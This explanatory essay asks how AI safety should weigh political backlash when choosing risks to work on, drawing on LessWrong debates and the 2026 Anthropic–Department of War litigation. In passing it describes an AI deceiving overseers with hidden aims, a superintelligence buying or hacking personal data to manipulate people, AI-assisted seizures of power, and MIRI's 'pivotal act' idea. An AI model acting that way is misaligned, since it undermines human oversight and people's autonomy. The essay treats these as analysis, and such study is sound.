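# How AI safety should weigh its own political exposure when choosing which risks to work on

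## The question and the exchange that posed it

AI safety is the field of researchers, advocates, funders and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of its work has no natural opponents, since hardly anyone wants an AI system to deceive its own developers. But researchers who study how AI strengthens state surveillance, or how it could give a few people control of a country, are examining what particular governments, armies and large companies do or may want to do. Those institutions can cut off funding, refuse access, pass hostile laws and ruin reputations. People in the field therefore disagree about whether it should avoid such subjects to protect the rest of its work.

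In 2023, a post about privacy started a blunt version of that disagreement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers argue about their work.

### markov's case for privacy

In *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* (2023), the pseudonymous user markov asked why so few people in AI safety campaign for privacy technology. To change what someone believes or wants, markov argued, a manipulator needs a working model of that person, and more data makes for a better model. Humans already manipulate each other quite well with crude models. Company servers hold much richer material, and any identifier that appears in several databases (an email address, a phone number, a browser fingerprint) lets someone join them into a single record. markov hoped that no such combined database existed yet, but thought a superintelligent system could easily build one by buying data through shell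 companies or hacking the companies that hold it. Companies racing each other might also train their models on private data they already hold.

markov's name for the resulting harm is "epistemic failure", a loss of people's grip on what is true or on what they themselves value. It could take several forms. An AI system might enforce today's values on all later generations, or slowly pull people's preferences towards its own. People might come to rely so heavily on proxies for reality that they can no longer steer their society, a scenario that markov took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Or a system with hidden aims might simply deceive its overseers. markov claimed only that privacy would help with these cases and buy some time, and conceded that it does little against an AI that sets out to kill people directly. The proposals were modest too: end-to-end encryption with users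 holding their own keys, distributed storage in place of company servers, and the ability to run AI models on one's own machine.

Other users pointed out real weaknesses in this. One, who had worked for several years on machine learning for advertising, noted that most people fall into behavioural groups, so a system can manipulate a careful person using a model built from similar people who were careless. Another suggested that a model learns most from the first data it gets, so a thirty-year-old with an ordinary online history may already have revealed 90% of what a model could learn about them. markov accepted much of this and settled for the narrower aim of protecting "small pockets of sanity" such as the minds of alignment researchers. This change matters for what follows because work with a small benefit can justify only a small risk to the field.

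The strongest reply, though, was about something markov had left out. The post opens by setting aside "government panopticons", along with hackers and nosy strangers, because markov says they do not pose existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future). markov gave no argument for the exclusion, and it fits badly with the rest of the post. markov described mass data collection as a "robust agent-agnostic process", a term from the researcher Andrew Critch, and explained that "agent-agnostic" means it does not matter who carries the process out. If so, markov should worry about a security agency holding the database about as much as an advertising company holding it.

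### The reply

One commenter went straight for that exclusion. This was very probably trevor, another pseudonymous LessWrong user, who pressed the same worry elsewhere: in *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits* (2023), trevor warned of damage to the AI safety community, or even its decimation. The reply to markov is angry and compressed, and its claims come out of order. Set out as an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

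1. Nobody can run large behavioural-data systems at full scale unless intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), defend and dominate them. The commenter cited data poisoning and backdoors in operating systems as reasons. So markov's line between commercial and government surveillance does not hold.

2. AI safety should not treat the matter as an existential risk, because that would mean stepping on the toes of "powerful and dangerous people".

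3. The field is already in a delicate position. People close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong ties to AI safety, are already interfering with gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new or stronger abilities) and with the advance of AI itself. Both matter to armies. Provoking the NSA on top of that would be reckless.

4. A privacy technology that really worked would upset relations between states, and the powers concerned would turn on it and possibly on all of AI safety.

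5. The surveillance technology is in any case already locked in, since governments have thoroughly adopted it and need it to survive.

6. Research on the subject should go on, but in a way that lowers the chance of retaliation against the field.

The commenter offered no document for these claims, only a background in Washington and three years of worrying about the issue. The claim that agencies "dominate" the data systems is especially hard to check from outside, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that agencies buy data. Another user in the thread asked why markov was relaxed about the sale of personal data, given how openly the US government talks about the data it buys on the open market. If agencies are customers of the data trade, a campaign to shrink it would reduce their supply, whether or not they dominate the data systems. markov's proposals would therefore affect government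 interests, even though markov had tried to leave governments out.

Predicting retaliation is a bigger leap, because an agency could dislike encrypted storage without punishing a community of researchers for recommending it. The commenter pointed to other posts for the reasons a state would bother. The claim that the technology is locked in is also in some tension with the fear that a few people near LessWrong could build something that disrupts geopolitics. The two are consistent only if "locked in" means that states would fight to keep the technology, rather than that nothing could dislodge it.

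The commenter agreed that AI safety was neglecting the subject, told markov to keep researching it, and expected the field to get into trouble anyway if it knew nothing about it. But the commenter objected to the public campaign and the label "existential risk".

### How big a risk is, and who should work on it

The reply goes wrong in its label, or at least runs two questions together there. One is how large a risk is, meaning how likely, severe and permanent the harm would be. The other is whether AI safety, as a field with limited money and allies, should work on it. The commenter made a claim about size, that this is not an existential risk, but supported it with a reason that bears only on the choice of work, that saying otherwise would anger dangerous people. Their anger doesn't change the size of the risk, just as the asbestos industry's treatment of doctors who say asbestos causes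 lung disease doesn't change whether it does.

On a more charitable reading, "should not be considered so" may be advice that researchers, whatever they privately believe, should not publicly say that state surveillance threatens humanity's future. That position is coherent and perhaps wise, but it is a claim about tactics and doesn't change the size of the risk.

How large a risk is and whether AI safety should work on it are separate questions, and merging them can mislead people outside the field. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI-driven surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent, but lowers their estimate of the risk because the topic is politically dangerous to work on. Funders, civil liberties groups and legislators who read the lower figure will take it as a judgement about surveillance. Some of them may have much less to fear from an angry agency than an AI safety organisation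 does, and they would have been the right people to take the work on. If the researcher leaves the estimate alone, they can say that the risk is large and that somebody else should lead on it. Conversely, a modest risk may be well worth the field's time if nobody powerful objects and the work takes few resources.

### A test with no column for damage

One source of the confusion is the way many people in and around AI safety choose problems. They usually judge a problem by its importance (how much harm it does), its tractability (how far extra effort would reduce the harm) and its neglectedness (how little effort it gets now). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy created this framework, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, developed it further with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses "scale"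 for importance and "solvability" for tractability, and adds "personal fit", which concerns the worker rather than the problem.

The factors have a quantitative form. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. For an easy problem a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage, for a hard one perhaps 1%. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three-factor framework for focus area selection* describes how 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale and adds the scores, which comes to the same thing as multiplying the factors themselves:

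value of one more worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources that one worker adds)

If 100 people are working on a problem, one more adds 1% to the resources. If doubling the resources would solve 10% of the problem, that person would solve very roughly 0.1% of it. The problem's importance determines how much that is worth.

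Markov's topic, privacy, has mixed results on this test. markov reported almost no interest in privacy within AI safety, so it is neglected there, though plenty of people outside the field work on it. The objections about behavioural groups and old data suggest low tractability, and the whole thread was a dispute about importance. Now suppose the extra worker takes up privacy, an agency takes offence, and a public funder cancels a grant for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The formula leaves out the loss to interpretability because it counts only what the worker adds to privacy and assumes everyone else's budget stays the same.

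The framework's existing factors cover only part of the loss. Opposition that blocks the privacy campaign itself belongs under tractability, because the same effort then solves less of the problem. Harm to interpretability does not belong there, and it has even less to do with importance, which is roughly where the commenter put it. 80,000 Hours warns that informal use of the framework can lead to double counting. That could easily happen here, since someone who has already given a risk a lower score because it is dangerous to work on may then reject the work for the same reason. The framework's makers present it as one tool among others, so the missing term is not a serious flaw, but anyone who cares about damage to the field has to count it separately and openly.

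### Terms for the missing term

A *powerful actor* is a government, agency, army or large company that can seriously harm a field. *Backlash* is action against a field by those who feel threatened by it, through money, law, access or reputation. It can also target a single organisation. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models to spy on Americans or to kill autonomously, the department declared the company a "supply chain risk". The blog post *What does privacy mean now* describes this as a form of embargo.

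That harm fell on the company that had refused. *Spillover* is harm that spreads from the people who did the contested work to others in the same field. If one think tank publishes a report on police cameras and the interior ministry then stops taking calls from every group that works on AI safety, the other groups have suffered spillover. The commenter's whole argument depends on spillover, because without it, people who want to take on the NSA would be putting only themselves at risk.

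*Political exposure* is the chance that a line of work brings retaliation or lost support, multiplied by the size of the loss. A 5% chance of losing a $2 million grant is an exposure of $100,000. If the same work put ten groups at that risk of each losing a grant of that size, the exposure would be $1 million, and nine tenths of it would fall on the other nine groups, which may never have heard of the project.

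The project causes only part of that expected loss. *Baseline hostility* is the opposition a field would face even if it avoided the contested work. Suppose there was a 3% chance that a minister who dislikes AI safety would have cancelled the first grant anyway. The *added exposure*, which exists only because someone does the contested work, is then 2% of $2 million, or $40,000. A group deciding what to work on should weigh only the $40,000, since avoiding the contested work would not save the rest.

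*Lock-in* means that something can no longer be changed. The commenter claimed this about surveillance technology, and an example would be a camera network that no later government would dare to take down. People can also claim that hostility is locked in, for instance when an agency has already decided that the field is an enemy and will not be persuaded otherwise.

### The work at issue

The argument bears on four kinds of work in particular.

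Limits on government use of AI, such as a ban on using it for mass domestic surveillance, are the most direct challenge to a state. Enforcing them also requires someone who can inspect secret programmes, which few agencies welcome. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay on OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, points out that classified settings increase the potential for abuse because they make abuse much harder to detect.

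Privacy technology is less confrontational in tone, but it takes data away from companies and agencies alike, whatever its designers intend.

Researchers who work on AI-assisted seizures of power study how a head of government, a general or a company's leadership might use AI systems to take control of a state without the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has usually needed. This research can offend people in power even if it accuses no one, because it has to describe which offices would make a takeover easy, and the people who hold those offices may read it.

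Supporting regulation of large developers risks backlash mainly from companies, some of which employ safety researchers and give them access to models. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists, among the common arguments against slowing AI, that the people who build it are friends of the safety community and that this friendship helps get safety taken seriously inside the laboratories. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls people warning the advocacy group ControlAI of "downside risks" and advising it to stick to current issues. He says they were wrong, because in little more than a year the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 came to support its campaign for binding regulation. This is decent evidence that open advocacy can find allies, but weaker evidence about backlash, which would come from companies or security agencies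 and might take longer than a year to arrive.

Political exposure depends on how people work on a risk as well as which risk they choose. In the LessWrong thread *NYT on a tech cold war with China and relevance to AI safety*, one user feared covert state operations against people who want to slow AI down. Another replied that the field was several steps away from that danger, because these advocates did not propose sabotage or obstruction and mostly wanted to persuade researchers to work on something else.

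## What provokes powerful actors against a field

The commenter who replied to markov assumed that a field gets into trouble by threatening something powerful people need. Others in AI safety think that outsiders react to any group that gathers power, whatever its aims. Still others worry most about guilt by association. Someone who fears threatening government agencies will avoid work that interferes with the NSA, but those worried about guilt by association may think such work is fairly safe, as long as nobody in the field posts about political issues such as immigration.

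### Threatened interests

The fullest version of the commenter's view comes from trevor (2023), in *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*. The argument starts from the needs of states and works down to the field:

1. A state's survival and its strength in war depend on information warfare, the contest over what rivals, allies and its own citizens believe.
2. Information warfare depends on the best available systems for studying and steering human psychology.
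3. Those systems now improve mainly through AI research, because other ways of improving them bring diminishing returns.
4. AI safety is trying to slow AI research.
5. So AI safety may already be treading on the toes of states.

trevor puts a question mark after the last step. The third rests on a point about secrecy. A social media company could hire more psychologists to label its data, but any of them might go to the press, as Edward Snowden did with the NSA's secrets. With better AI the company can get users to label the data themselves, and fewer employees need to know what it is for.

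In this chain, the attempt to slow AI provokes powerful actors, even though nobody has campaigned against surveillance. Slowing AI is close to what many people in the field most want. If trevor is right, the field would face much of the same hostility whether or not it opposed surveillance.

trevor has respectable sources for the first step. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in 2004 that governments increasingly compete over credibility. The historian Audra Wolfe described what the Vietnam War did to the Jasons, a secret group of physicists who had advised the Pentagon since 1959. Newspapers published summaries of some of their reports in 1971. An antiwar group then printed several members' names, protesters besieged a Columbia University laboratory for three days, and several Jasons resigned. A military that has lost scientists this way has a reason to care what scientists think.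 But in this episode activists pressured researchers who worked for the state, so it isn't an example of a state punishing a field.

trevor's second and third steps failed to convince many readers. trevor claims that the power of manipulation research grows about tenfold every four years, and that large technology companies can probably already steer people without their noticing. One supposed technique is the "clown attack", which puts people off an idea by showing them ridiculous people who hold it. A LessWrong user complained that trevor routinely makes improbable claims of conspiracy without empirical evidence. Another thought it about 70% likely that somebody had deliberately run a clown attack, and suggested the ridicule of the Covid lab-leak theory as an example, but saw no sign that AI companies were doing it.

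In a longer objection, one critic asked why so many political movements work against the interests of American intelligence agencies if those agencies are so good at persuasion, and why left-leaning Silicon Valley failed to stop Donald Trump in 2016. When Elon Musk bought Twitter, outsiders got an unusually clear look inside the company, and the critic saw two sides fighting over how harshly to moderate the left and the right, neither with a deep understanding of influence. trevor answered that platforms show people clumsy attempts at influence because these make them feel safe, while manipulation that users notice drives them away and so gets filtered out. This makes the claim very hard to test, because people would see clumsy influence whether or not skilled manipulators existed.

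The thread under *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* gives some reason for caution about such claims. markov's post originally said that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, had real influence on voters. A commenter pointed out that its data was too crude for that, and markov agreed to remove the line. Another added that the firm had good commercial reasons to exaggerate its power. There is better evidence for the general idea that AI can persuade people. A LessWrong user cited a preregistered randomised trial in which language models with access to personal data persuaded people better than humans did, though the user would have liked a larger sample. But the trial doesn't show that agencies have spent a decade refining a secret apparatus.

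A good part of the argument holds even if all the claims about secret capabilities are false, because it doesn't need steps 2 and 3. States want AI for war and intelligence, and AI safety wants to slow its development or restrict its uses, which is enough for a conflict of interest. Officials will defend a programme they believe in, even if they are wrong about what AI can do. Governments also evidently value ordinary surveillance. trevor quotes a 2019 count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found Chinese firms' "safe cities" surveillance technology in 46 countries. A campaign against such surveillance would threaten something governments have paid for, whether or not anyone can hack a human mind. But the idea that AI safety researchers are already under psychological attack does depend on the claims about secret capabilities, as does most of trevor's urgency.

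The argument is weakest on the step from threat to response. An agency has to notice the field, believe that it makes a difference, decide to act, and then harm more than the group responsible. In another post, trevor offers a partial answer, using gain-of-function research as the example. A powerful official or a corrupt clique might decide that the way to restart such research is to target its most effective opponents. Even if the plan wouldn't work, they might pursue it because it would look good to somebody's boss. This is a believable account of bureaucracies, but it would apply to almost any critic of any government programme, and most critics never suffer for their criticism. One reader of that post doubted that there was any conflict, since effective altruism seemed to him a distilled form of what Western elites already believe, and suggested that more of its members should take jobs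 in national security.

The argument is stronger when someone refuses a government's specific request. *What does privacy mean now* describes the Department of War's action against Anthropic as retaliation for the company's refusal. If that is right, the refusal explains the action without any appeal to hidden psychology.

### The appearance of seeking power

In 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued on LessWrong that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. People in the field raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values that AI systems acquire, prefer to hire and fund people who share their worries, oppose the release of some research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and recruit students.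 Ngo thought that any effective group does some of this, but that AI safety does more than most advocacy groups because its members reason from consequences, feel great urgency, and focus on elites.

Outsiders cannot inspect motives, and they know that people who want power usually have a good explanation for why they need it. So they often ignore the explanation, look at how the balance of power would change, and resist if one group would become much stronger. Ngo saw this resistance in public attacks on AI developers for withholding models, complaints about billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, AI ethics researchers asking *whose* values AI would follow, and the rise of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI. He expected worse, because more people would realise that control over AI is a form of power, and some of them would be very good at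 fighting for it.

He wrote that people easily overrate bad publicity and that trying to avoid it often does more harm than the publicity would, so he did not conclude that the field should hide. But damage to a reputation accumulates, and it encourages a tribal mood in which both sides find it harder to think clearly.

A later episode seems to fit Ngo's explanation. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately accused certain safety advocates of serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. These are accusations of hidden power. But safety rules would bind OpenAI, and safety groups told TechCrunch that the industry was trying to intimidate its critics. Someone with money at stake has reason to call an opponent power-hungry,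 since the public dislikes power-hungry people. The accusations may therefore be a way to protect threatened interests, and the episode cannot settle which explanation is correct.

Some of Ngo's readers also objected that his employer, OpenAI, was itself seeking enormous power and would probably benefit if AI safety had less influence. Ngo added a disclaimer to the post. His job is a fair reason to read his advice carefully, but it doesn't affect whether outsiders distrust groups that accumulate power.

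A more substantial objection was that nobody had measured how AI safety compares with other movements. One reader asked whether it really sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, and noted that environmentalists had spent over $30 million on lobbying in a single year and had political parties in 90 countries, five of them in governing coalitions. A hostile newspaper article had put AI safety's lobbying at around $2 million. Ngo replied that he had only said "most" advocacy groups and that movements differ in too many ways for a neat comparison. These figures don't settle the matter, since raw totals make the younger and smaller movement look less power-seeking. It doesn't need to be settled, because a group can provoke resistance without being the most ambitious.

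The discussion then illustrated Ngo's point well. Several users argued at length about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, had ever planned to take over the world. For some years MIRI discussed a "pivotal act", in which someone would use a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. The usual example was melting the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. MIRI's defenders said it meant to give others a blueprint and did not expect to be in charge. A critic joked that people in AI safety need at least fifty terms for taking over the world. Ngo said the debate missed the point, because outsiders can't check a group's promise to use great power well, so they react to the power itself.

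Powerful actors may also miss distinctions that insiders care about. A member of Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that his group could not even receive money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and should not count as part of the same power base. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian assuring a Muslim neighbour that he has nothing to do with the Baptists. The neighbour sees shared friends, similar motives and many of the same policies. If Ngo is right, suspicion can spread without malice, even from one organisation to others that actively dislike it.

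The hardest objection to answer concerned environmentalists, who exist largely to make polluters pay for damage they now cause for free. One reader argued that polluters would have resisted the new expense however environmentalists came across. Another thought the size of the backlash still depended on the campaigners, and that strident demands for small gains at a large, visible cost might have made it much worse. AI safety is in a similar position whenever it asks for rules on developers.

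The causal claim is the weakest part of Ngo's account. Asked how AI safety's behaviour had produced the accelerationists, he said that its attacks on open-source AI had given scattered online enthusiasts a common enemy, and that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, had pushed some principled libertarians the same way. A reader objected that accelerationists want the fastest possible technological progress and would have fought anybody who wanted less. Ngo acknowledged that he had no evidence he could easily show to others, only impressions from knowing people on both sides. The opponents organised after AI safety had both gained influence and made proposals that threatened their plans, so the timing doesn't show which provoked them. A group that gained a lot of influence without threatening anybody's plans would help separate the two explanations, but neither Ngo nor his critics identified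 one.

### Guilt by association

An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 argues that AI safety should not take up a second cause. In its example, an astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also keeps posting about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is if she has so much attention to spare.

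The essay allows for "load-bearing" politics, which the mission needs because the field wants governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties. It warns against "hobby politics", such as opinions on the Middle East, immigration or housing, because these comments draw on credibility that the whole field shares. When a prominent researcher says something about immigration, people who disagree trust the researcher and their colleagues a little less. If such comments mostly lean one way, AI safety begins to look like part of one party's package and the other party stops listening. The concern is that this polarisation, the sorting of opinion along party lines, will bring legislation to a halt.

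The essay uses climate change as a cautionary example. The issue became partisan even though campaigners had a universal message and a popular symbol in polar bears. According to the essay, this happened partly because carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions presenting climate as a left-wing obsession. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international coordination, also resembled things the left already wanted. Activists then took up one unrelated cause after another, which confirmed what the industry had told sceptical Republicans. The essay concludes that support from both parties is unstable and needs constant work, especially as hostile actors will try to destroy it.

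This history supports the interests account at least as well as it supports the essay. By the essay's own account, industry opposition came first, and industry supplied the money. If oil companies would have spent just as much against activists who only ever talked about carbon, staying on topic would have made little difference. The author would reply that activists who strayed from carbon made the companies' work easier, which is quite plausible. But the essay doesn't compare them with a movement that faced similar opponents and stayed on topic, so the size of the effect is a guess. One reader also found the story too simple, because likely voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, split roughly in half on climate action. This reader thought AI safety might divide nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right.

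The essay lists licensing and treaties as necessary politics and housing as a hobby, but it does not classify state surveillance, which matters more for the present question. One of the central aims it gives for AI safety is that humanity is "not fully disempowered", which seems to allow work against an AI-assisted dictatorship. A reader made this case, arguing that AI would most likely kill everyone by first creating an extreme imbalance of power between people, and that the field should therefore be warier of power and closer to the left. The reply was that much of the left regards AI as a scam or worries mainly about smaller harms, that Republican politicians such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis are worried too, and that Republicans will hold power until at least 2028.

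The essay's line therefore depends on one's view of the mission, and the audience draws its own line. A legislator who has never heard the argument about permanent dictatorship may see a campaign against government databases as an ordinary civil liberties cause, or as an attack on the party in power.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives nearly the opposite advice. It faults a technical community for sounding the alarm before it had a broad coalition, and points out that protests with hedged demands, such as asking each company to commit to pausing if all the others do, can rally only so many people. Anger at unaccountable AI billionaires reaches many more. A coalition built on that anger would bring the field more allies, but probably also some determined enemies among the companies. Whether this increases the field's political exposure overall depends on whether the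 allies or the enemies matter more, and the essay on second causes largely leaves out the allies.

An older dispute on LessWrong shows how hard it is to weigh these risks. After a user posted a review of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and intelligence, another user wanted posts about the book banned. He argued that the review had more potential for backlash than anything else he remembered on the site, and that the site's reputation was tied to that of AI safety research. He thought a ban on the most inflammatory subjects would affect fewer than five posts a year, and compared it to the site's existing norm against politics, which he did not think had hurt discussion.

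His opponent replied that the ban could itself damage AI safety. He argued that people with the right temperament for the work are often frustrated by subjects they cannot discuss elsewhere. When they find a forum that discusses those subjects calmly, they stay and later learn about AI risk, but a forum that censors out of fear looks to them like everywhere else. He compared the proposed ban to a Pascal's mugging, in which someone gives up something certain because of a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and he wanted better evidence before accepting the ban.

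Neither the ban's advocate nor its opponent had much evidence. A transgender user said they had committed to the community for exactly the reasons the opponent described. The advocate had stayed for the quality of the discussion and didn't think the subject mattered. But he was invited to a specialist alignment forum because of work he posted on LessWrong, which suggests that damage to the site could also harm the field. The opponent conceded that political posts had driven some people away, and sensibly proposed asking former users why they left.

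Nobody in the quarrel identified who would retaliate or how, and this is the weakest part of the association account in general. An agency that loses a database has a motive to retaliate and some means of doing so, while a reader who dislikes a book review can stop reading. For the review to cause harm, many people would have to withdraw a little support, or an enemy with another reason to attack would have to find it useful.

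### Where the predictions differ

The accounts can all be partly true, but they imply different rankings of the field's possible projects. The table shows how much exposure each account predicts each project would add.

| Kind of work | Threatened interests | Appearance of seeking power | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing state surveillance | High, from agencies that would lose a capability | Low, unless the field asks to be the inspector | Uncertain; depends on whether the audience sees it as part of AI safety |
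| Building privacy tools | Low while few people use them, high if they work at scale | Low, since users gain the control | Low, unless one party adopts the cause |
| Regulating developers | High from companies, and from armies if it slows AI | High, since the field may help decide which models are legal | Moderate; the mission needs it, but it resembles the left's existing preferences |
| Commenting on unrelated causes | Usually low | Low | High |

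The sharpest conflict is over work on state surveillance, which on the interests account is among the most dangerous things the field could take up. Ngo thought that work to prevent the concentration of power was much less likely to look like a power grab. Both could be right about different people, since an agency might be furious while the public warmed to the field. The net exposure would then depend on whether public sympathy can protect a research group whose funding or access an agency controls.

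Privacy tools seem to carry the least political risk when they achieve little. An encrypted messaging system with a few thousand users threatens nobody, and the commenter who replied to markov feared only a tool that really worked. A small pilot that provokes no backlash is therefore weak evidence of how powerful actors would react to the same tool at scale.

The accounts mostly agree that work on regulating developers is likely to bring trouble, but Alfour reports that open campaigning on this issue won over British legislators. A field that avoided everything in the table's riskier cells would therefore give up work with a record of success.

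The rows also affect each other. One participant in the LessWrong thread *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* argued that rules on large training runs would need increasingly invasive monitoring, that governments would be unlikely to choose the version that protects privacy, and that they would end up deciding which machine minds may exist. To someone with that fear, an AI safety organisation that supports regulation but is silent about state surveillance looks like an ally of the surveillance state. Also arguing for strict limits on what governments may monitor would offend some agencies, but it would give the organisation a better answer to people who suspect it of wanting control.

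## Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance, and what followed

People who fear retaliation against AI safety and people who dismiss that fear have mostly argued from analogy and from guesses about how officials think. The Department of War's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, a company that campaigns publicly for AI safety, gave both sides a real case to examine. It is unusually well documented because the lawsuits that followed forced officials to produce internal documents and explain themselves to judges.

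### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024, and for a long time Anthropic's safety rules caused no trouble. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After 18 months of vetting, the Department of War cleared Anthropic for top secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military customers a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers, letting them analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations. The policy always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the contract.

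In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. He also thought "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For instance, an agency that lawfully buys location records might use AI to work out the daily habits of millions of people.

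The Pentagon also had a serious argument, that elected governments and the law decide what armed forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes over part of that decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could hardly wait for that during an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

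On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The department had tolerated Anthropic's two exceptions for about two years, but they now conflicted with a general rule. Anthropic's political exposure had grown even though its position on these uses had not changed. A research group that picks a politically safe subject today could also become exposed after a change of minister.

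### The orders of 27 February

By then the dispute was becoming public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

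Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

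The two posts contain all the complaints that people in AI safety worry about. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, the suspicion of power-seeking that Richard Ngo had described. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth mocked its "effective altruism", so guilt by association also played a part. But the dispute began with a conflict of interest, because the department wanted to use Claude without limits set by its supplier. The worst name-calling came after the talks stalled, which suggests that it did more to justify the punishment than to cause it.

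On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the department's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The department's whole analysis for the first designation was a four-page memo by Michael. The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on the draft contract. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the first designation in California and the second in Washington.

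### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin suspended the orders and the § 3252 designation. Lin (2026) left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully. She objected to everything beyond that. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if officials worried about the chain of command, they could simply stop using the product. She called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

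She issued her final judgment on 27 August. By the legal site Mondaq's count, Anthropic won four of its five claims and lost only the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The free speech claim matters most here. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

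Michael's memo supplied much of the evidence about motive. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level rose when it insisted on limits beyond the law, and rose further when it claimed a role in approving operations. He said it rose again when an Anthropic executive asked about the use of Claude in a military operation, and when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department therefore rated Anthropic's software as more dangerous partly because the company had argued with the government in public. Lin saw this as direct evidence of retaliation. She also noted that nobody in the government had called Anthropic untrustworthy until newspapers reported the dispute, and that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

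The government's security case had mostly failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, but Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They argued instead that the department had lost trust in Anthropic, and said it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin didn't believe them, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone seeing a threat, and because Michael was still negotiating after the designation.

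She was surely right about the scale of the punishment, since worries about military software don't explain why the Department of Health and Human Services had to stop using Claude. Her account of the trigger is less convincing. Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected his terms, and Michael put the terms first in his list. Lin pointed to a government filing which implied that accepting the terms would not have removed the fear of sabotage, but it is hard to believe that Trump would have issued his order on 27 February if Anthropic had signed on the 26th. The refusal probably set off the response, and the publicity made it much harsher.

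### The appeals court

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard the challenge to the FASCSA designation, was far more deferential to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

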